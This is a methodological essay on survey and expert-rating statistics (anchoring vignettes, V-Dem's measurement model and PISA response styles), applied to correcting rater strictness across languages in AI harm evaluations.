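The correction depends on response consistency, which means that each person uses the same thresholds for themselves as for the people in the vignettes. CHOPIT therefore assumes that c is the same for both kinds of rating. Someone who feels inferior to others might require more evidence to credit themselves with "a lot of say" than to credit Alison with it, and the correction would then subtract the wrong thresholds.

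The method also depends on vignette equivalence: everyone has to perceive the same level in a given vignette, apart from random error, which is why θ(j) does not vary between respondents. King and colleagues found this assumption failing while developing health questions. They considered describing a healthy person as someone who can run 20 kilometers, but some people in pretests in sub-Saharan Africa thought that anyone who would even consider running so far must be peculiar, if not mentally ill, and so less healthy than someone who could run only five.

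Equivalence is also open to question in the political efficacy survey. Alison's influence comes from an opposition candidate who is about to win, and Chinese respondents had no experience of such a national election. They may have imagined her position differently from Mexicans who had just lived through one. The model's estimates placed the five vignettes in the intended order, from 1.28 for Alison down to 0.62 for Moses, but two populations can agree on the order and still disagree about how much say each person has.

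An imperfect correction may still be better than none. *Anchoring Vignettes* expresses the result as

corrected rating = actual level + (bias in self-rating − bias in vignette ratings).

If a person's habits raise their self-rating by 1.0 and their vignette ratings by 0.6, the correction reduces the bias from 1.0 to 0.4. If the same habits raise the self-rating by 0.2 and the vignette ratings by 1.0, the correction makes the bias worse, changing it from 0.2 to −0.8. According to the guide, such cases should be rare because the same person answers both questions, but tests of this claim have not been very encouraging.

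### Tests on health and work disability

Researchers have since given vignettes to country experts who rate democracies and to students taking PISA, but most applications assume that the method works. *Slipping Anchor?* (Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and colleagues, 2011) tested both of its assumptions using a survey of older people in England. The study used ratings of memory and concentration from 1,782 people and of mobility from 1,280. Each person rated their own difficulties and those of three people described in vignettes.

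Their test of equivalence uses the perceived distance between vignettes. If everyone perceives each vignette at the same level, that distance cannot depend on the reader's education or wealth. In both areas of health, it varied statistically significantly with the readers' traits (p of about 0.001 or less). Yet over 93% of respondents had ranked the vignettes consistently with the intended order, so a check of the ranking would have found little wrong. Because the test measures each vignette against a reference vignette, it cannot detect a group that perceives all of them as worse by the same amount.

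To test response consistency, Bago d'Uva and colleagues estimated the thresholds that people apply to themselves in a second way, using memory and reasoning tests for cognition, and walking speed and reported difficulty with specific tasks for mobility. If two people have the same results on these measures but describe their own abilities differently, the difference presumably lies in their thresholds. These thresholds did not match the ones estimated from the vignettes (p = 0.003 for cognition and p < 0.001 for mobility).

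That comparison assumes that the tests measure everything about health that varies with people's traits. A weaker test, which compares only the distances between thresholds, does not need this assumption. It still rejected consistency for mobility but not for cognition.

People under 65 who were out of work show what can go wrong. They reported more trouble with concentration and memory than their test scores would predict, but they did not judge the people in the vignettes by the same strict standard. Bago d'Uva and colleagues had expected this, since people may exaggerate their own health problems to justify not working but have no reason to exaggerate a stranger's. They did not find the same pattern for mobility.

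The correction also failed a more practical test, because it lowered the correlation between self-ratings and the objective measures from 0.508 to 0.459 for cognition and from 0.421 to 0.401 for mobility. In most comparisons between groups, the vignettes shifted the estimates in the same direction as the objective measures. The clearest exception was ethnicity, where the two methods went in opposite directions, but only about 1% of the sample belonged to an ethnic minority, roughly 20 people for cognition and 15 for mobility.

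*Vignettes and Self-Reports of Work Disability* (Kapteyn, Smith and van Soest, 2007) shows how much results can depend on the choice of vignettes, although it did not test the assumptions directly. Dutch people report far more work-limiting health problems than Americans do, although they are at least as healthy by most measures. Nearly 2,000 Dutch and 672 American respondents rated 15 vignettes, five each about pain, emotional problems and heart disease. The researchers then estimated how many people aged 51 to 64 would report a work disability if everyone used American thresholds.

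| Vignettes used for the correction | Netherlands | United States | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8% | 22.7% | 13.1 points |
| All 15 | 28.3% | 22.8% | 5.5 points |
| Emotional problems only | 24.3% | 22.8% | 1.5 points |
| Pain only | 28.2% | 22.8% | 5.4 points |
| Heart disease only | 32.9% | 22.8% | 10.1 points |

Differences in thresholds account for more than half of the gap with all the vignettes, nearly all of it with the emotional vignettes alone, and less than a quarter with the heart vignettes alone. The estimates fit the researchers' expectation that people in the two countries would differ most in how they judge the more subjective conditions. They also cast doubt on the idea that a person has one set of thresholds for all kinds of disability.

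In *Anchoring Vignettes and Response Consistency* (2011), Kapteyn, Smith, van Soest and Vonkova asked members of an internet panel to describe and rate their own health. In a later interview, they showed the same people vignettes that were really descriptions of their own health. A consistent respondent should rate both alike, as long as the description captures their health properly and their health hasn't changed. Kapteyn and colleagues found consistency for sleep. For mobility, concentration, breathing and emotional state, either consistency or one of these assumptions failed, and part of their analysis suggested that the assumptions were the bigger problem.

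Thresholds can also differ considerably within one population. *A Hard Test of Individual Heterogeneity in Response Scale Usage* (2016) used vignettes in three national surveys in Qatar, whose citizens are unusually homogeneous. How respondents used the scales for economic well-being and political efficacy still varied with age, sex, education and social class. The analysis depends on the two assumptions and does not test them, so it is evidence that vignette ratings differ between these groups, but not that the correction is accurate. The results suggest that a panel of university graduates may be a poor guide to how strictly other people in their country rate.

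### Question order and the choice of vignettes

King and colleagues recommended asking for the self-rating first and then presenting the vignettes in random order. They were concerned that the vignettes would influence the self-rating, and that the influence would depend on which vignette came last. Hopkins and King (2010), in *Improving Anchoring Vignettes*, reached the opposite conclusion from randomized experiments in a telephone survey and an online survey. Respondents who read the vignettes first were more likely to define the scale in the same way as one another. Hopkins and King see this influence as a way to explain the question. They also tried merging the two steps by having people compare themselves directly with the person in the vignette, but the answers were less consistent and less informative.

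The vignettes should be close to the thresholds the researcher wants to compare. The ideal vignette for detecting a difference between two countries has a level between their thresholds, so that people in one country tend to put it in a higher category than people in the other. In the political efficacy survey, the five vignettes gave the most information about the lower thresholds in Mexico and the upper thresholds in China, because the Chinese thresholds were much lower than the Mexican ones.

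One vignette is enough in principle to estimate CHOPIT, but King and colleagues typically used five to seven. They advise piloting a larger set and discarding the vignettes that contribute little. *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses* (King and Wand, 2007) develops formal methods for making this choice.

Bago d'Uva and colleagues suspect that equivalence failed partly because their vignettes contained vague phrases such as "often makes mistakes" and "some light household work". Readers can differ as much over the meaning of "often" as over the meaning of "moderate difficulty". The researchers recommend stating exactly what a person can do and how frequently a problem occurs.

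### Vignettes for harm ratings

In a harm test, the vignettes can be shared model outputs, which every rater judges along with the outputs under test. The evaluator chooses them so that their harm varies as little as possible between places and falls near the thresholds. Suppose the outputs under test are medical advice, and the evaluator writes three fixed answers to a parent who asks about medicine for a toddler's fever. Output 1 gives the right dose but doesn't suggest checking the label. Output 2 gives twice the right dose. Output 3 gives ten times the right dose and tells the parent not to call a doctor.

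Group A's thresholds are again 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, and group B's are one unit lower. Ignoring rating error, the two groups give these ratings:

| | Latent harm | Rating by group A | Rating by group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 2 |
| Output 2 | 3.0 | 3 | 4 |
| Output 3 | 4.0 | 4 | 5 |
| Model's answer in language A | 2.0 | 2 | |
| Model's answer in language B | 2.0 | | 3 |

The model's answer gets a 2 in language A and a 3 in language B. Each rating falls between the same group's ratings of output 1 and output 2, which is position 3 of 7. The correction correctly removes the one-category gap between the raw ratings.

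The same set of outputs works badly at the top of the scale. Suppose the model gives an answer with a latent harm of 4.8 in both languages. Group A rates it 5, higher than it rated output 3, so the answer gets position 7. Group B also rates it 5, but it gave output 3 a 5 too, so the answer gets position 6. The model looks slightly safer in language B only because the stricter raters have no category above 5. A milder third output that group B would rate 4 would avoid this error.

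The correction can miss small differences in strictness. If group B's thresholds were only 0.4 lower than group A's, both groups would still rate the three outputs 1, 3 and 4, and the evaluator would see no difference. But an answer with a latent harm of 2.2 would get a 2 from group A and a 3 from group B. Adding a fixed output with a harm of 2.3 would reveal the difference, because 2.3 lies between the two groups' thresholds. Real data are more informative than this example because ratings contain error. The stricter group would rate output 1 as a 2 somewhat more often, and CHOPIT can use such differences in frequency.

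Response consistency seems easier to defend for harm ratings than for surveys about people's own lives. The English respondents who were out of work had a reason to judge themselves differently from a stranger. Someone rating a chatbot's medical advice has no such reason, and judges both the fixed outputs and the model's answers as texts that somebody else will read. Exceptions include a rater judging an insult to their own religion. Raters may also judge more carefully if they can tell which items are being used to check them.

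A more serious threat to consistency arises when the fixed outputs cover a different subject from the outputs being tested. Dutch and American respondents used similar thresholds for heart disease but quite different ones for emotional problems. Raters may likewise agree about overdoses but differ sharply about insults. The three fever outputs would then be of little use for measuring how strict raters are with hate speech, so a test that covers several kinds of harm needs separate fixed outputs for each.

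This requirement makes equivalence harder to achieve. Wrong doses for toddlers are appealing as fixed outputs because toddlers' bodies react to them in much the same way everywhere, though the harm may be greater where the nearest hospital is a day away. The harm of insults, political jokes and sexual advice varies much more, and evaluators most need to know how strict their raters are on these subjects. The outputs with the most stable harm may therefore come from the subjects where a correction matters least.

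As with any shared outputs, if the fixed outputs were all more harmful in group B's setting by the same amount, the correction would wrongly attribute the difference to stricter raters. The equivalence test used on the English data would not detect this error. It could detect a single output whose harm had changed relative to the others, which is a reason to draw the fixed outputs for each kind of harm from situations that local conditions affect differently.

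An evaluator can also state the setting in the item. For example, raters could judge a joke about a king alongside a note that the user lives in a country where such jokes lead to prison. The note holds constant one important source of variation in harm, although raters who have lived under such a law may still picture the consequences more vividly. It also makes the item less like the outputs raters usually see, which have no note, and this weakens the case for response consistency. A reasonable compromise is to attach a short note of the same form to every output in the test.

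If each rater judges 300 outputs, five fixed ones add less than 2% to the work, so every rater can be asked to judge them. These ratings need extra care, however, because a rater who misjudges a fixed output can distort the correction of all 300, whereas a survey respondent who misjudges a vignette spoils the correction of only one self-rating. The evaluator could show the fixed outputs at the start, as the experiments by Hopkins and King would suggest, and mix them in again later without marking them. Comparing the repeated ratings would reveal careless mistakes and whether a rater had become stricter or more lenient.

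## Varieties of Democracy: raters who link countries

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg, asks experts to score countries on more than 200 political questions, in most cases for every year since 1900. Its data are structured like those from a multilingual harm test. About five experts rate each country on each question, and most rate only their own country, so a low score may reflect the country's politics or the experts' strictness. V-Dem uses vignettes like those in the political efficacy survey and also relies on bridge raters, who judge more than one country.

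One question asks how free a country was in a given year from political killings, meaning killings of political opponents by the state or its agents without due process. Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, list five possible answers, which in short are:

- 0: Killings are systematic, and top leaders typically approve them.
- 1: Killings are frequent, and top leaders don't actively try to prevent them.
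- 2: Killings are occasional, and top leaders typically don't approve them.
- 3: There are a few isolated killings, which top leaders don't approve.
- 4: There are no political killings.

Higher numbers mean fewer killings, so a strict expert gives lower numbers. Experts can't look up the answer, because governments hide such killings. Two experts who agree that the police murdered six dissidents in a year may still disagree about whether that is "occasional" or "a few isolated cases".

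### Thresholds that cluster by country

V-Dem's item response model works like the threshold model for harm ratings. Experts perceive a country's actual level of freedom with some error, and their thresholds determine which category they choose. Each expert r has their own thresholds, t(r, k), and their own typical error size. CHOPIT had to predict thresholds from traits such as age and education because each respondent gave only a few ratings. Most V-Dem experts rate a century or more of one country's history, so the model has many more ratings from each expert.

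The model also assumes that experts on the same country use the scale in similar ways:

t(r, k) = country average for threshold k + personal deviation,

country average for threshold k = world average for threshold k + country deviation.

Both deviations have a mean of zero and a variance of 0.2, on a scale where the actual levels have a standard deviation of roughly 1. (Strictly, this applies to thresholds divided by the expert's typical error.) Before any ratings are used, the model therefore assigns a 95% probability to a country's average threshold being within about 0.9 of the world average. Two experts on different countries can differ in both deviations, so under these assumptions their thresholds are on average about 1.4 times as far apart as those of two experts on the same country. Pemstein and colleagues chose 0.2 after experiments and long discussion of what differences were reasonable,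 and call the choice "somewhat arbitrary".

Experts with smaller errors count for more in the final score. *IRT models for expert-coded panel data* (Marquardt and Pemstein, 2017) describes, for example, an expert on Russia who rated the Stalin years as the freest from political killings in the whole period, the reverse of what the other experts thought. A shift in thresholds can't explain a reversed trend, so the model treats this expert as unreliable and gives their ratings little weight.

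The model measures reliability by agreement, so it could overcount agreement when ratings don't change. Five experts who each give a peaceful country a 4 for sixty years might seem to have agreed sixty times, although each may have made only one judgment. V-Dem therefore counts any stretch of years in which no expert changes a rating as a single observation. A harm test has a similar problem if hundreds of the outputs are nearly identical refusals.

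### Bridge coders and their home countries

V-Dem calls its raters "coders". A bridge coder rates a second country over a long period, usually from 1900 or from 2005 onward. Suppose country A's experts rate their country 3.2 on average and country B's experts rate theirs 2.4. One of A's experts, who agrees with her colleagues about A, also rates B and gives it 3.0. B's experts appear to be 0.6 stricter than she is, and therefore stricter than her colleagues. Correcting for this reduces the gap between the countries from 0.8 to 0.2. The model makes this kind of correction separately for each threshold. Because thresholds cluster by country, one bridge coder's ratings also inform the estimates for her colleagues.

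An expert on a peaceful country may give it a 4 in every year, which does not show where they would draw the line between "frequent" and "systematic". *The V-Dem Method for Aggregating Expert-Coded Data* (2018) explains that bridge coding is most useful when the two countries have had different histories, because the expert is then more likely to use the whole scale. V-Dem at first encouraged experts to choose such countries. It now asks them to choose countries that have few bridge coders, according to Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026) in *Methodology*.

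There are still too few experts who link countries. In the published version of their paper, *IRT Models for Expert-Coded Panel Data*, Marquardt and Pemstein (2018) counted the links for the political killings question, which 1,171 experts had answered for 174 countries. The typical country shared at least one expert with 22 others, but 11% of countries shared experts with five or fewer and about 4% with none. The links were also concentrated in a few years. For a typical observation (a year, or a stretch of unchanged years), the experts who rated it had also rated only four other countries, and for 18% of observations they had rated no other country. A country can therefore have no links in the years of its civil war even if it has good links in a quiet recent year.

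V-Dem has since recruited more bridge coders and now has some 600 to 700, who rate 2.5 countries each on average. Only one to three countries per question remain completely unconnected. But Coppedge and colleagues report from their tests that even this much bridge coding doesn't fully solve the problem of comparing countries.

More bridge coders would not help if they apply different thresholds to different countries. The model doesn't allow for this, though Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge that it may happen. There is some reason to worry that it does. Among the personal traits Coppedge and colleagues examined, only the expert's country of origin consistently predicted ratings, and domestic experts were harsher.

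It isn't clear whether these experts are harsh in general or only about their own country. A generally harsh expert doesn't bias the results, since the model can estimate that person's thresholds. But suppose experts rate their own country 0.4 lower than they would rate an identical foreign one. Countries A and B are equally free, and local experts give each a 3.0. A bridge coder from A gives A a 3.0 and B a 3.4. The model then estimates that B's experts are 0.4 too strict and wrongly raises B above A. A bridge coder from B would cause the opposite error, so the errors cancel if each country supplies equally many bridge coders. If they all come from A, adding more of them only makes the wrong estimate look more certain.

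### Lateral coders and the jumps they caused

Rating a century of another country's politics is a lot of work, so V-Dem also had about 350 experts rate several countries for a single year, usually 2012. These lateral coders rated 5.5 countries each on average, and some rated as many as 14. One lateral coder can thus link many countries' experts, but only for that one year.

When V-Dem added these ratings directly to the model, some countries' scores jumped. A country's 2012 estimate drew on its regular experts and several outsiders, while its 2011 and 2013 estimates drew on the regular experts alone. If the outsiders rated the country more favorably, its score rose in 2012 and fell back in 2013, though nothing had changed there. Most of the jumps were well within the margin of error, but they looked like real changes in the country.

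V-Dem now copies all the ratings of such a country-year into a separate case and treats the copy as a vignette. The copy helps estimate the experts' thresholds, while the country's published score comes only from experts who rated it over several years. Pemstein and colleagues point out two drawbacks. The regular experts' ratings for that year count twice, and the published score leaves out the outsiders, even though their ratings should in principle make it more accurate.

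The change also leaves a deeper problem unsolved. If the outsiders had only used the scale differently, the threshold estimates should have absorbed most of the difference. Pemstein and colleagues think that some outsiders actually saw the countries differently. In that case, the copied ratings still distort the threshold estimates, because the model treats disagreement about a country as a difference in strictness. The graph is smooth again, but part of the error may have moved into those estimates, where it is harder to see.

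The same thing could happen with harm ratings. A bridge rater who knows the second language less well may miss a slang insult and rate the output as mild. The model would then treat the local raters as too strict and lower its estimate of the harm.

### Vignettes as extra cases

V-Dem added vignettes in its 2015–16 round. Each describes an imaginary country in an unspecified year, so any expert can rate it. The model treats vignettes like other cases, but far more people have rated them. V-Dem writes each vignette to fall near a particular threshold and gives the vignettes prior means spaced evenly between −1.5 and 1.5 on the latent scale. An expert who has given every real case a 4 must also rate imaginary cases in which the police kill people.

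The first round had 116 vignettes for 31 questions and reached 599 experts from 94 countries. Vignettes now cover nearly all the expert-rated questions, but experts who choose to rate them typically get vignettes for only a random fifth of the questions they have answered. So in a single round, about one of a country's five experts on political killings would rate the vignettes for that question. Experts who left the project before V-Dem introduced vignettes never rated any.

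Some vignettes also worked badly. Experts often disagreed about which of two imaginary countries was worse, and when they do, their ratings provide little information about thresholds. The project was too large for V-Dem to pilot many versions of each vignette or pick out the good ones in advance. V-Dem checks the vignettes after each round and writes new ones where necessary. In 2018 it replaced about 20% of the worst-performing ones. This check can find confusing vignettes but, as in the health surveys, it cannot detect that experts in one country see a vignette as worse than others do if everyone still ranks it correctly.

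### What the model does when links are thin

The Netherlands is an example of a country that the model has too little information to compare with the rest of the world. The experts who rated it scored freedom from political killings as high before and after the Nazi occupation and much lower during it. Their ratings for 1960 to 2012 varied a good deal, although most scholars would agree that killings in those years were isolated or nonexistent. For 2013–14, all the experts chose "nonexistent".

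Pemstein and colleagues first fitted the model with a vague prior. A prior is the distribution assumed for the scores before the ratings are taken into account, and this one placed every country-year near the world average, with a standard deviation of 1. With this prior, the Netherlands' scores for the years outside the occupation moved toward the middle of the scale. The score for 2013–14 fell below the earlier ones, even though that was the only period in which every expert gave the top rating.

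A top rating shows that a country's score lies above the expert's highest threshold, but that threshold could itself be low. The rating also puts no upper limit on the score. Without good links to other countries, the model can lower the Dutch scores and the Dutch experts' thresholds together and still fit the ratings almost as well. The vague prior favors the lower scores because they are closer to zero. The drop in 2013–14 probably reflects the loss of some experts, since the prior has more influence when fewer people rate a case.

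V-Dem's solution was an empirical prior, which centers each country-year on its own average rating:

prior center = (average rating of this case − average over all cases) / standard deviation across cases.

The average gives more weight to experts who say they are confident. With this prior, the Dutch scores stay high and 2013–14 gets the highest score of all, which is surely closer to the truth. But the correction comes from assuming that Dutch experts use the scale like everyone else unless there is evidence that they don't. Pemstein and colleagues describe the empirical prior as starting from an assumption of no DIF, and they warn that it won't correct for DIF where links are sparse.

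The assumption is reasonable for the Netherlands, because historians know a good deal about political killings there. With harm ratings, whether two populations use the scale alike is usually the thing in dispute. Consider again the two groups that rate no common outputs, with averages of 2.0 for language A and 3.0 for language B. Suppose each language has 100 outputs, one rating point equals one unit of latent harm, and each group's strictness has a variance of 0.2 around the world average. Treating the average ratings as exact and ignoring individual differences within groups, different priors give these results:

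| What the prior assumes about the outputs | Estimated harm gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All outputs center on one common value | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Each output centers on its own average rating | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Each language has its own unknown average | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The third row uses a prior standard deviation of 2 for the difference between the language averages. The first prior in effect assumes that the two sets of outputs are equally harmful, and the second that the two groups are equally strict. The Winsteps manual recommends trying both assumptions when the data fall into separate blocks. Here, however, the assumptions are implicit in the priors, and the standard error is small under either one. The third prior at least produces a wide margin of error, but its estimate still leans toward the raw gap of 1.0 because the model assumes that groups rarely differ much in strictness.

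### Simulations against plain averages

Nobody knows the true level of political killings in every country, so Marquardt and Pemstein tested their models on simulated data. They took the average expert ratings as the truth and kept the real pattern of who had rated which country and year. They simulated new ratings from experts whose thresholds and reliability they controlled. They created 21 conditions, from experts who were all alike to a "nightmare scenario" in which about 18% rated in the wrong direction, and repeated each one three times. They compared six versions of the model with the plain average and an older scaling method.

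When the experts used the scale the same way and were equally reliable, the models did about as well as the average rating. When experts differed a lot, models that allowed for those differences came much closer to the truth. The model with separate thresholds and reliability for each expert, which is close to what V-Dem uses, was the safest choice overall. A simpler model, in which each expert shifts all thresholds by the same amount, did better only when the shifts were so large that they often exceeded the distance between the lowest and highest thresholds.

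A later study, *Estimating latent traits from expert surveys* (Marquardt and Pemstein, 2021), compared methods under several assumptions about how experts arrive at their ratings. The average again did about as well as the models when errors were small and worse when they were large. Models that did not cluster experts into groups performed poorly under most assumptions. Giving every rater free thresholds is therefore not enough, and with sparse data it can be worse than taking the average.

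The most surprising result in the 2018 paper is that the models still substantially beat the average when no expert rated more than one country. Without those links, the ratings contain no information about a shift that all of a country's experts share, so the improvement has to come mostly from discounting unreliable experts and adjusting for differences among experts on the same country. The paper measures error over all country-years together, which combines these gains with any failure to compare countries. The result therefore doesn't show that the models can compare populations without links.

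The simulations also made the models' task easier in one respect, because they set the strictness of each country's experts at random, independently of how bad things were there. Marquardt and Pemstein themselves suggest that someone who studies a country with many killings may call a given number "occasional" when other experts would call it "frequent". If experts on violent countries are generally more lenient, the ratings make violent and peaceful countries look too similar, and a model with few raters linking countries will preserve most of that error.

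V-Dem has found something similar among its historians, who rate the years before 1900 and the first two decades after. Many of them scored those two decades higher than the experts on the twentieth century did. Pemstein and colleagues attribute this to the historians being used to a period when most countries scored worse. Raters who spend weeks reading a badly behaved model's outputs may become lenient in the same way. V-Dem now asks new experts, whose main task starts in 2005, to rate 1900, 1925, 1950, 1975 and 2000 as well, and their scores have since come closer to those of experts who rated the whole period. This is another reason to show harm raters the fixed outputs at the start.

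### Choosing and checking links for harm ratings

The number of bridge raters a harm test needs depends on how consistent they are, but V-Dem's assumptions allow a rough calculation. Suppose each bridge rater provides an independent estimate of group B's strictness with a standard error of 0.6, and that strictness has the usual prior variance of 0.2. The model then combines the average of these estimates with the prior assumption that group B is no stricter than the rest.

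| Bridge raters | Share of the measured difference that the model corrects | Remaining standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.45 |
| 1 | 36% | 0.36 |
| 3 | 63% | 0.27 |
| 10 | 85% | 0.17 |
| 30 | 94% | 0.11 |

With a single bridge rater, the model leaves almost two thirds of the measured difference in the harm scores. Such a limited correction is sensible because one person may be eccentric, but "we corrected for rater strictness" can then describe a very partial correction. Under these assumptions, ten bridge raters would be a reasonable target, ideally with about half from each population so that any special harshness toward their own group's material cancels out.

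These raters should judge outputs from the whole scale. Most outputs in a safety test are harmless, so a random sample would mainly show where people put the line between ratings of 1 and 2. As with fixed outputs, the evaluator should include outputs near each threshold for each kind of harm. Otherwise the test may repeat V-Dem's pattern, in which a country has many links overall but none for the years that matter most.

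An evaluator can check for missing links by listing which groups share raters or outputs, but a group linked only by one careless rater would pass that check. Refitting the model with different priors is more informative. If the estimated harm gap between two languages is near zero when all outputs share one prior center, and near the raw gap when each output has its own, the prior is determining the estimate. The evaluator can also check whether fitting reduces the uncertainty about a group's strictness. In the table this uncertainty starts at 0.45, and if it is still about 0.45 after fitting, the ratings have added almost no information about the group's strictness.

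The evaluator can also add a known error to the ratings. For example, they could draw a random half from all of group B's ratings, including those of any shared outputs, and move them up one category. This raises the group's average rating by half a point, as if its raters were stricter, so the estimated harm should barely change. If the harm estimates for language B rise by most of that half point, the model can't separate strict raters from harmful outputs. The evaluator should then collect more links or report the range of gaps that the different priors allow.

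## PISA student questionnaires: correcting for response style

Besides testing students in many countries, PISA asks them about their attitudes and their teachers, often by having them agree or disagree with statements on a four-point scale. Each student describes only their own interest in mathematics, for example, or their own teacher, so PISA can't link countries through raters who know both, as V-Dem can. Researchers have tried to make up for this by studying how each student uses the scale.

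They had a particular reason to suspect the answers. Within most countries, students who are more interested in mathematics do better at it. Between countries the relationship reverses. Students in Finland, Japan and South Korea do well and report little interest, while those in Brazil, Indonesia and Tunisia do poorly and report a lot. Kyllonen, Burrus and colleagues (2010), in *Cross-Cultural Comparative Questionnaire Issues*, list the correlations with mathematics scores in PISA 2003, including these:

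| Scale | Students within a country | Country averages |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in mathematics | 0.16 | −0.74 |
| Attitudes towards school | 0.05 | −0.72 |
| Belief in one's mathematical ability | 0.34 | −0.20 |
| Confidence about specific mathematics tasks | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Confidence about routine computer tasks | 0.31 | 0.63 |

The sign stays the same for questions about specific tasks, which leave less room for interpretation. Students who judge their general ability may compare themselves with their classmates, and those in some countries may have learned to be modest. But the reversal could also be real, since a demanding school system might both raise scores and put students off the subject. The student-level and country-level correlations describe different things and don't have to agree, yet researchers have often counted it in a correction's favor when it made the country-level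 correlation positive.

### Vignettes in PISA 2012

In PISA 2012, students rated three fictional teachers before rating their own. One sets mathematics homework every other day and always returns the answers before exams, one sets it once a week and always returns the answers before exams, and one sets it once a week and never returns the answers before exams. Students said how far they agreed that each teacher "is concerned about students' learning". In the field trial, Kyllonen and Bertling found that negative country-level correlations between students' answers and mathematics scores became positive after they recoded the answers relative to such vignettes.

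In *Effects of anchoring vignettes on comparability and predictive validity of student self-reports*, He, Buchholz and Klieme (2017) applied the same recoding to responses from 296,415 students in 64 countries and regions in the main study. The standardized weight linking teacher support to mathematics scores rose from −0.02 to 0.10. The ranking by teacher support changed much more. Albania, Kazakhstan and Jordan were in the top five before the correction, and the top five afterward were Shanghai, Hong Kong, Macao, Singapore and Taiwan.

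There are reasons to doubt that students in East Asia hold their teachers to a higher standard, although these results fit that theory. A country's average rating of the worst fictional teacher correlated strongly with its mathematics scores (0.65), while ratings of the other two did not (0.08 and 0.12). *A Note on Construct Validity of the Anchoring Method in PISA 2012* likewise reports that a single vignette may be responsible for the reversal. Students in high-scoring countries may have stricter standards, or they may have read the vignette more carefully. Students who put the teachers in the wrong order averaged 454 in mathematics, compared with 481 for the rest. The share of students who made this mistake ranged from 11% in Russia to 63% in Albania. If vignette ratings partly measure how well students read, a score computed from them will correlate with achievement regardless of what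 the students' own teachers are like.

The treatment of ambiguous cases may have added to this. When a student's position among the vignettes was uncertain, He and colleagues used the highest possible value in their main results. High numbers on this questionnaire mean disagreement, so the rule seems to have scored many weaker students as having the least supportive teachers. That would raise the correlation with achievement even if the students had answered at random.

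von Davier, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *The Effects of Vignette Scoring on Reliability and Validity of Self-Reports*, show that vignette scoring can indeed increase correlations and reliability when the answers are random draws unrelated to anything. One likely reason is that the recoding compares every item on a scale with the same few vignette ratings, so an odd vignette rating moves all the recoded answers together. He and Van de Vijver (2016), in *Correcting for Scale Usage Differences among Latin American Countries, Portugal, and Spain*, found that the recoding raised the average reliability of the teacher support scale from 0.77 to 0.90 in nine countries. In light of the random-answer result, that increase is weak evidence of better measurement.

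*The potential of anchoring vignettes to increase intercultural comparability of non-cognitive factors* reports slight improvements for some scales and disappointing results for others. He and colleagues also tried correcting ratings of teacher support with vignettes about classroom discipline. The resulting scores correlated only 0.44 to 0.48 with those corrected using vignettes about teacher support, so one set of vignettes can't work for every topic.

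### Counting extreme answers

Several response styles can distort ratings. Extreme responding means choosing the ends of the scale regardless of content. Midpoint responding means preferring the middle category. PISA's four-point scales have no middle category, but students can still avoid the ends. Acquiescence means agreeing regardless of content, even with two statements that contradict each other.

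Countries differ in response style. Lu and Bolt (2015), in *Examining the attitude-achievement paradox in PISA using a multilevel multidimensional IRT model*, estimated extreme responding in 56 countries from students' answers about science attitudes in PISA 2006. Country averages ran from −0.69 in Thailand to 0.55 in Tunisia, a gap of about 1.7 times the standard deviation among students within a country. But only 31% of the variation was between countries. *Clusters of cultures* cites a study that found more acquiescence in Spain, Italy and Greece than in Germany, France and England.

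The simplest measure of extreme responding is the share of a person's answers that fall at either end of the scale. Greenleaf, who studied response styles in the early 1990s, and later Buckley took this count from varied items outside the scale they wanted to correct, so that it would reflect habit more than opinion. An analyst can then estimate by regression how scores rise or fall with the index, and subtract that part:

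corrected score = score − slope × (person's index − average index).

When Buckley corrected the PISA 2006 data for response style, the strong negative relationship between country averages became much weaker and no longer followed a straight line.

Lu and Bolt object that this correction subtracts the same amount from everyone with the same index, whatever their attitude. Suppose a rater on a five-point harm scale exaggerates every distance from the midpoint by 50%. An output that deserves a 2 gets 1.5 on average, and one that deserves a 4 gets 4.5. The first rating is half a point too low and the second is half a point too high, so subtracting the same amount from both can't correct them.

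### Models with a style dimension

Item response models can handle this by giving each person two latent values, one for the attitude and one for extreme responding. The nominal response model assigns each category a weight:

weight of category k = exp(a · s(k) · attitude + b · e(k) · style + c(k)).

For four categories, s is 0, 1, 2, 3 and e is 1, 0, 0, 1, so a higher attitude shifts probability toward the higher categories and a more extreme style shifts it toward both ends. The letters a, b and c stand for properties of the item. The probability of a category is its weight divided by the sum of all four weights.

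An item response tree (IRTree) models each answer as two decisions. The person first agrees or disagrees, which depends only on their attitude, and then chooses how strongly, which depends on both attitude and response style.

The two models sound interchangeable but correct by different amounts. Take a student with an average style and a second student with the same attitude, whose odds of choosing an end over the category next to it are twice as high:

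| | Strongly disagree | Disagree | Agree | Strongly agree | Average (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average style | 10.0% | 20.0% | 30.0% | 40.0% | 3.00 |
| More extreme, nominal model | 13.3% | 13.3% | 20.0% | 53.3% | 3.13 |
| More extreme, tree | 15.0% | 15.0% | 19.1% | 50.9% | 3.06 |

The student still agrees 70% of the time in the tree, but this rises to 73% in the nominal model. The nominal model therefore counts more of a high average as response style and removes it.

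Schoenmakers, Tijmstra and colleagues show how much this can matter in *Correcting for Extreme Response Style* (2023). They compared how hard students in Malaysia and Costa Rica said they worked at mathematics in PISA 2012. Malaysia's average was 0.36 standard deviations lower than Costa Rica's without a correction, 0.15 lower with the tree model, and 0.03 lower with the nominal model, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. They picked this pair of countries because the models disagreed about it, so the example doesn't show how often the models disagree.

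The simulations help explain when ignoring response style biases a comparison between groups. When two groups differed in extreme responding but the item's thresholds were centered on their average attitude, ignoring style did not bias the difference between the group averages. With off-center thresholds, ignoring style biased the difference by about 0.25 to 0.5 standard deviations, and using the wrong one of the two models still biased it by 0.15 to 0.2. Safety tests usually resemble the off-center case because most outputs are close to the harmless end of the scale. Raters who favor the ends of the scale will turn many 2s into 1s and far fewer 4s into 5s, so the tested model will look safer in their language.

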